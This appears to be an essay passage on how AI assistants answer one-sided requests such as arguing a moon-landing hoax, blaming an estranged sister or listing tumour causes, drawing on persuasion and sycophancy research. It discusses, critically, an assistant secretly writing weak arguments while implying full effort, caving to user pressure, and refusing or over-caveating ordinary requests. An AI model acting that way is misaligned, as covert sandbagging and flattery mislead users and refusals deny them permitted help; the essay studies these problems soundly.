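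In this market, producing a good justification takes skill and time, as does building a reputation that makes people trust it. Suppliers therefore justify beliefs that many people want to hold. Williams says that someone who wants to believe they don't have a drug problem usually has to find the reasons alone, because the wish is private. The account predates ChatGPT and covers political media more than machines, so what follows extends it.

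An assistant can write a justification tailored to one person in a few seconds. This matters little for the moon hoax, which many videos and books already argue for. The assistant adds a tidier version, which the woman may trust because the assistant was right about her tax return. It matters much more for the quarrel, because no published source argues that this particular sister was wrong. Until recently, anyone who wanted that case made had to write it themselves or persuade a friend to make it. The friend might have met the sister, and could get bored or lose patience. People who ran out of reasons sometimes had to reconsider.

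A supplier's usual excuse, that the customer would have got the same thing elsewhere, is therefore fairly good for the moon prompt but poor for the sister prompt. Another assistant might write the same page, but if they all do, the companies still share the responsibility.

A defender of the assistant can point out that anyone who receives five reasons why the sister was wrong can get five reasons why she was right by typing one more line. That is true, and for some people it will be enough. But Williams cites research in which partisans gave up money to avoid reading the other side's arguments, and people like that don't avoid those arguments because they are hard to get.

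As arguments become easier to produce, they should also become less convincing, since a case that an assistant would write for any position is hardly evidence. The debater wouldn't mind, because she needs material, not an endorsement. But the person who wants the sister to be at fault needs the page to sound like a fair judgement, and it would be less useful if it were plainly written to order. This suggests that the assistant's complicity lies mainly in seeming impartial. A barrister who argues one side in court misleads nobody about taking a side, because everyone knows which client is paying, but giving the same speech while posing as a judge would be fraud.

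### Adding, refusing and quietly altering

Still, one extra sentence may not interfere with anything. The man with the headaches gets the whole list he asked for, and he can ignore the sentence about how rare tumours are or ask for a version without it. Bullock's list of ways to interfere also includes deceiving and threatening people, and adding a sentence is among the mildest forms of interference.

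He can't unread the sentence, however, and this would matter if he had decided not to know. If he had written "don't tell me the odds", including it would clearly override his choice and the assistant would need a better reason to do so, but he gave no such instruction.

The assistant's purpose also matters. Someone selling a car who mentions the new tyres and the good radio ought to mention the failing brakes too, and nobody would call that paternalism, because the seller is trying to avoid misleading the buyer, not to improve the buyer's mind. The tumour list consists of sincere claims about headaches, and without the odds it is misleading in much the same way. An assistant that adds the odds to avoid misleading the man is being honest about its own answer. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition covers mixed purposes, so if the designers also hope to improve the man's beliefs, the addition might still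 count as partly paternalistic, but it would no longer need the paternalist's justification. A debate brief with correct facts doesn't mislead its reader in this way, so honesty gives no similar reason to add a paragraph to it.

Refusing is a much more drastic response. It gives nothing to the user, or to the student and the debater who sent the same words. It would also often fail Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof, because a man who gets no answer about his headaches is no better informed than before and may go to a worse source. But a refusal is at least obvious to the user, so the woman with the moon prompt can complain or look elsewhere.

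If an assistant quietly alters the task, the user can't object, because she doesn't know about the change. Suppose the assistant accepts the moon prompt but deliberately picks feeble arguments, or words them so that they will fail to persuade. The woman might end up with a truer belief, but she would wrongly think she had seen the best case for a hoax. The debater would go into her round with a bad brief and find out only when the other team responded. Bullock's example of well-meant deception is a tutor who falsely tells students that there will be a surprise exam, so that they revise more often. The lie works until they compare notes with last year's students, and after that they have reason to doubt whatever else the tutor says. An assistant with millions of users would have the same problem on a larger scale, and the distrust would be deserved.

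Asking first is the only option that by definition avoids paternalism, since paternalism means acting without consulting the person. But everyone who sends the prompt then has to answer a question before getting what they came for. Sometimes the question also reveals the information it offers. A doctor who asks Daphne whether she would like to hear some good news has already told her. An assistant that asks the man whether he would like to know how unlikely a tumour is has also told him that it is unlikely, though he is less likely than Daphne to mind.

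## How can an assistant do the task without feeding self-deception?

An assistant can respond to "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked" in at least seven ways. For each, the table shows what the debater would lose and how the response could fail with the woman who suspects a hoax if she is determined to be persuaded.

| Reply | Cost to the debater | How it can fail with the woman |
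|---|---|---|
| Write the case as asked | None | She gets a fluent case with no sign of how weak it is |
| Write it and label it as one side | A line to delete | She knew that already |
| Write it and add the strongest counterpoint | A few sentences to cut, though they may help her prepare | She finds a reason to dismiss it |
| Write it and say how much each fact proves | A less forceful brief | She keeps the facts and skips the rest |
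| Ask what the text is for | A delay | She says it is for a debate |
| Answer whether the landing was faked, then write the case | A paragraph to scroll past | She decides the AI is biased and goes straight to the list |
| Decline | She has no brief | She asks another assistant and takes the refusal as a sign that she is right |

None of these will stop someone determined to believe in the hoax. They differ more in how they help a person who would take a correction seriously if she saw one. An assistant can combine several of them.

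### What a label can do

A label such as "this is only one side" is a general warning to be careful, and general warnings tend not to work well. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed this in 1984 with people who held strong views on capital punishment. Participants read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in such experiments usually think the study they agree with is better, and come away more convinced of what they already believed. Asking participants to be as objective as possible, like a judge or a juror, didn't prevent this. But the bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

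An assistant could end the moon list with a question like that: "If the photographs did show stars, would that convince you the landing was real?" If she would say no, the missing stars shouldn't count for much either. But Lord and his co-workers gave people both studies to read, while she has only one side. A similar exercise also closed only about half the gap in Leung and Urminsky's search experiments.

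A label is more useful if it tells her something new. She knows the list is one-sided because she asked for it, but she may not know that even the best case for a hoax is weak. The debater would also want to know that before choosing her strategy.

This distinction helps in applying the companies' own rules. Anthropic says Claude may add a caveat to a persuasive essay, but it criticizes excessive warnings and condescension about what users can handle. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models to cut unnecessary caveats, and said the change reflected user feedback. The debater's brief doesn't need a note saying that the assistant doesn't believe in a hoax, since she knows that. But the reply to the man with the headaches needs a sentence on how rare brain tumours are, because he probably doesn't know and will act on what he reads.

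### Adding the other side

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested radio talks on American soldiers. The talks argued that the war with Japan would last at least two more years, and one version also mentioned opposing arguments. That version worked better on soldiers who had disagreed at the start, while the one-sided version worked better on those who already agreed. People who ask an AI to argue for their own belief are like the soldiers who already agreed.

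In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise opposing arguments and refute them are slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that raise them without refuting them are slightly less persuasive. William McGuire had shown in the 1960s that people who read a weak attack on their belief together with a rebuttal were better at resisting later attacks, an effect he called inoculation.

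This means an assistant can make things worse by trying to be balanced. If it writes the case for a hoax, mentions NASA's explanation for the missing stars, and then rebuts it, the woman may find this more convincing than a plain list. She may also be harder to persuade when her husband brings up the same explanation. The debater needs the rebuttal because the other team will raise the explanation, but a counterpoint is useful to the woman only if the assistant doesn't answer it. The average differences in this research are small, though, and the participants had not asked for the messages they received.

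More recent evidence shows what a counterpoint should contain. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The 2,193 participants in its two experiments were mostly firm believers, with an average belief of about 81 out of 100, so they are a better guide to the woman with the moon prompt than the undecided people in the experiments on promoting conspiracies. Participants described a theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI then argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers varied how the AI argued.

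| How the AI argued | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The usual way, with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| Told to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| With replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| In what participants thought was a debate | 11.9 |
| After a warning that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the usual one. The groups were too small to detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had modest effects. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single tailored message, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The researchers estimate that the single message retained 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to about 100%.

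These results suggest that an assistant can disagree openly and in fairly few words, as long as it gives relevant facts. They don't show that one sentence would be enough, since even the shorter replies averaged nearly 200 words. The AI also knew why each participant believed the theory, whereas the moon prompt includes no reasons. And the AI argued only against the theory, so the experiments don't show what happens when an assistant adds a counterpoint to the list a person asked for.

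Unrequested material can also have social drawbacks. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added arguments to group discussions. In one of its two studies, people felt they had less opportunity to take part when the bot was present. A user alone with an assistant doesn't have to compete for a turn, but a debater who keeps receiving her opponents' case may still feel that the assistant is in her way.

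### Accurate facts and open limits

An assistant could say how strongly each fact supports the user's belief instead of adding a separate counterpoint. For instance, it could say that the loss of the original Apollo 11 tapes shows careless archiving but is weak evidence about whether the landing happened. This goes further than keeping the facts accurate, which wasn't enough by itself in the experiments on promoting conspiracies.

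An assistant that wants to weaken a case might do so secretly. Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so, though Claude doesn't have to give its reasons. Anthropic uses the term "deceptive sandbagging" for deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. If an assistant leaves fabricated confessions out of a debater's brief arguing that the moon landings were faked, it can say, "I've left out claims that are simply false," so that the debater knows the omission is deliberate.

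One of Anthropic's programming examples is a good model for this. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but need not fix them. Similarly, an assistant can tell the debater that her argument about stars is weak without turning her brief into a defence of NASA.

### Asking what the text is for

One question could settle whether the person sending the moon prompt is a debater or a believer, if they answered honestly. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but warns against asking more than necessary in simple agentic tasks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats clarifying questions as a way to avoid misunderstanding what a user wants. But OpenAI's models are not supposed to ask about a user's intentions just to decide whether to refuse.

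People can use the same words to request material for a debate and to find out whether a claim is true. Asking "Is this for a debate, or are you wondering whether it's true?" is helpful if the assistant will write a brief in one case and an explanation in the other. Similarly, a pharmacist asks whether a medicine is for an adult or a child because the dose depends on the answer. The user has a reason to answer truthfully, since a lie would get them a text that suits them less well.

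If the assistant refuses everyone who isn't preparing for a debate, it has no way to check who is telling the truth. Anyone who claims to be a debater gets the list, and the woman who answers honestly gets nothing. People would soon learn what to say. The question would also cast suspicion on a debater doing ordinary homework.

An assistant can avoid the delay by giving a usable answer first and then offering to adapt it. It should make the offer only when the adapted version would be really different, since such offers can become a habit. Another OpenAI update in March 2026 reduced what the company calls teaser-style phrasing, including replies that end with "If you want…".

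The companies' documents describe how they want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on rules that AI developers had published, using other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some topics such as regulated advice. Both models are now old.

### Answering the underlying question

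The underlying question in "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked" is whether it was faked. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether models become less sycophantic when someone turns a user's statement into a question. They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each one in ten other ways, including as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…").

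GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two AI graders scored the answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to the other versions scored much higher. Answers were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, and "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

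Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem. In one version, the model first rephrased the user's statement as a question and then answered it. In another, a separate model wrote the question and passed it on. They compared both with telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic". Lower figures below mean less sycophancy. Because the figures come from a statistical model, their order and rough spacing matter more than the exact values.

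| Instruction | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 1.13 |
| Respond without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Same model turns the statement into a question | 0.16 |
| Separate model turns the statement into a question | −0.55 |

So rewriting the input worked better than telling the model how to behave. The practical change may have been small, because the median score was only 1 out of 15. The graders were two of the three AI models being tested, and no users rated the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* web summary advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of saying what they believe. It leaves open whether the method works for questions with a factually correct answer or in longer conversations.

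The method also doesn't transfer well to one-sided requests, which are instructions rather than statements. If a separate model turned the moon prompt into "Was the moon landing faked?" and passed on only that, the debater would get an answer to a question she hadn't asked. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what users mean. Their scoring might also penalise a good debate brief, since a brief isn't supposed to disagree with the side it argues for.

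An assistant can keep the useful part of the method by answering the question first and then doing the task. The man with the headaches loses nothing this way, because the answer is probably what he most needs. The debater who sent the moon prompt has one extra sentence to read. Declining makes sense only when there are no true reasons to give, as with the user who wanted to know why newscasters were targeting them.

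### Replies to the three prompts

The replies below show how an assistant might combine these methods. The first reply in each pair is to the prompt alone, and the second is to a user who has also mentioned what the text is for. If the debater and the man in mediation didn't mention this, they would get the same first reply as everyone else, so that reply has to be of some use to them too.

A reply to "List the reasons my headaches could be a brain tumour":

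> Your headaches could be caused by a brain tumour, but that's very unlikely if they're your only symptom. About one person in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, and headaches are extremely common. Doctors take the possibility more seriously when headaches come with a first seizure, weakness or numbness on one side, trouble speaking, changes in vision, repeated vomiting or a change in personality. Headaches that get steadily worse over weeks, or are worse on waking or coughing, can also be a reason to investigate, although migraine and poor sleep can cause morning headaches too. A seizure, sudden weakness, confusion or trouble speaking, a sudden and extremely severe headache, or a headache with a fever and stiff neck needs emergency help. Any of the other signs is a reason to see a doctor soon. If your headaches are new and have lasted a couple of weeks, an ordinary appointment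 is sensible, and you don't need to keep testing yourself in the meantime.

A reply to the medical student, who has to build the case for a tumour in a patient with headaches:

> Your strongest evidence would be a sign that something is affecting one part of the brain or raising the pressure in the skull, such as a first seizure, weakness on one side, difficulty with language, loss of part of the visual field, or swollen optic discs. In the history, a headache that has progressed over weeks, or is new in someone over 50, fits a tumour better than one that has come and gone for years. Previous cancer would also support your case, especially melanoma or cancer of the lung or breast, because these often spread to the brain. Vomiting and pain on waking fit raised pressure, but migraine can cause both, so I wouldn't base the case on them. You could start with the sign that best locates the problem,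 then show that the timing fits, and finish with the scan you would request.

The symptoms overlap, but the man's reply starts with the odds because he will read everything after them as a possible description of himself. It also covers when to see a doctor and discourages the checking that can keep a health fear going. The student doesn't need reassurance about her own health, but she does need to know which findings matter most and, because her tutor will ask, what evidence there is against a tumour.

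A reply to "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked":

> The landing was real, and even the best evidence for a hoax is weak. These are the points people tend to find most persuasive, with the main answer to each. NASA seems to have recorded over its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, but copies survive. Shadows in some of the photographs aren't parallel, though uneven ground and perspective have the same effect in photographs taken on Earth. The United States badly wanted to win the space race, but the Soviet Union had just as much reason to expose a fake, and it didn't dispute the landing. The hardest thing for a hoax theory to explain is the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that the Apollo missions brought back, which scientists in many countries have studied. If this is for a debate, I can turn it into a brief for your side.

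A reply to the debater, once she has said which side she is on:

> I'd open with the motive and the tapes, because both are true and the other team will have to concede them. America needed to beat the Soviet Union, and NASA failed to keep the best record of the landing. When they say that copies survive, you can answer that nobody can now compare the copies with the originals. When they ask why the Soviet Union never exposed a fake, you can answer that a rival's silence is only indirect evidence, and that NASA controlled every camera at the site. I'd leave out the missing stars and the waving flag, because the other team can explain the stars by the camera's exposure and the flag by the rod along its top edge, and you will lose credibility. I don't have a good answer to the rock samples, so I'd keep your case on the broadcast and the photographs.

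The reply to the woman follows each hoax claim with the explanation, while the debater's brief follows each objection with a rebuttal. That makes the brief more useful to the debater but potentially worse for the woman, given the research on refuted counterarguments. The woman could get the same brief by pretending to have a debate, but she would still have read that the evidence is weak and that the brief can't explain the rocks.

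A reply to "Explain why my sister was wrong to cut me off":

> I'm sorry. Being cut off by a sister can hurt a lot. I don't know what happened between you, so I can't tell you whether she was wrong, only what would make it wrong. If she gave you no warning or explanation, that was unfair, because you had no chance to answer her or put things right. If it was over a single argument, ending all contact was probably out of proportion. I'd see it differently if she had told you several times what was bothering her, or if she didn't feel safe. She may see it that way even if you don't. What happened before she cut you off?

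A reply to the man preparing for mediation:

> I invented the details in this draft as placeholders for your own. "My sister ended contact with me in April. She hadn't told me she was considering it, and she hasn't answered the three messages I've sent since. I think she should have told me what was wrong first, so that I could respond. I have missed my niece's birthday, and our parents now have to invite us separately. I'd like to hear her reasons and agree on how we will talk about our parents' care." It would help to add dates where you can and take out anything you aren't sure of. I left out guesses about why she did it because she can deny them.

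The statement leaves out the sister's side because she will be there to give it. For the person who is alone with the assistant, it explains what its judgment would depend on instead of giving a verdict, and it asks a question whose answer would improve its next reply. Someone whose sister did mistreat them might hear that question as doubt, so the assistant should ask it without suggesting that they were probably at fault.

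### When the user rejects each counterpoint

Suppose the woman replies, "NASA would say that. Give me better evidence." Her reply makes it more likely that she believes the moon landing was faked. As an invented example, say 20 of every 100 people who send the moon prompt believe this, and 60% of believers but only 10% of the others dismiss the first counterpoint as a NASA lie. Then 12 believers and 8 others dismiss it, so 60% of the people who dismiss it are believers. If the same percentages hold for a second counterpoint, 90% of the people who dismiss both are believers. That figure is probably too high, since anyone who dismisses one counterpoint is more likely to dismiss the next.

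Her complaint about where the counterpoint came from is better evidence of what she believes than of what she wants. A debater would more often ask how to answer the counterpoint than complain about its source. She will probably be the audience for what the assistant writes next, so the assistant has less reason to treat her request as a debating exercise.

The assistant may be inclined to give in. *SWAY* (2026) cites a benchmark of long conversations in which many models changed their position under sustained pressure from the user. Dubois and colleagues cite work showing that models readily accept a user's rebuttal even when its reasoning is wrong, particularly if it is casually worded or argued in detail. If the assistant's third reply drops everything it said against the hoax, the woman may conclude that she has won the argument.

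An assistant that holds firm should still consider her objections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* showed in experiments that attempts to make models less sycophantic can also make them less willing to accept good corrections. The assistant should change its answer if she produces a new fact or a better argument, but not just because she repeats herself or sounds more certain. If she objects that the photographs of the landing sites come from NASA, it can reply that India's Chandrayaan-2 orbiter has photographed the Apollo 11 site too, which gives her evidence from a source she hasn't rejected.

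She may say that she has heard all the counterarguments before. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who had heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as people who hadn't. Those who had found the earlier arguments weak changed less. One better argument may therefore be worth offering, but many rounds probably aren't, because a single message achieved most of what a whole conversation did. About 5% of people in the full conversations dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with under 1% of those who got a single message.

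After that, the assistant can say once that it disagrees. If she asks for five more reasons, it can tell her that it has already given the best ones and the next five will be worse. This keeps her from mistaking the number of arguments for their strength, and it is useful to a debater too. The assistant doesn't have to pad the list to show that it is helpful.

For the man with the headaches, the change should be greater. If he rejects every reassuring point and asks about another symptom, another list or more reassurance could keep the worry going. The assistant should still respond to a new warning sign. Otherwise it can say it has no new information, encourage him to keep his doctor's appointment, and ask how much of his day the worry takes up. Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, but few would endorse asking about a tumour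 every night.

If the user in the sister prompt keeps rejecting the assistant's replies, the assistant may have misunderstood. "You keep defending her" could come from someone who wants an ally no matter what, or from someone who has just described years of bullying and received another paragraph about the sister's feelings. The assistant should check what the user has told it before deciding which is more likely. If the user has added nothing new, it can stop arguing for either side and ask what the user would like to happen now. Someone who wants to write to the sister needs a different reply from someone who wants to stop thinking about her.

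All of this depends on the assistant having access to the earlier messages. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT conversation can grow so long that the model can't process all of it, and users may not know which parts it can still access. The assistant may then offer the woman a counterpoint she rejected an hour ago, or repeat the list of symptoms that frightened the man.
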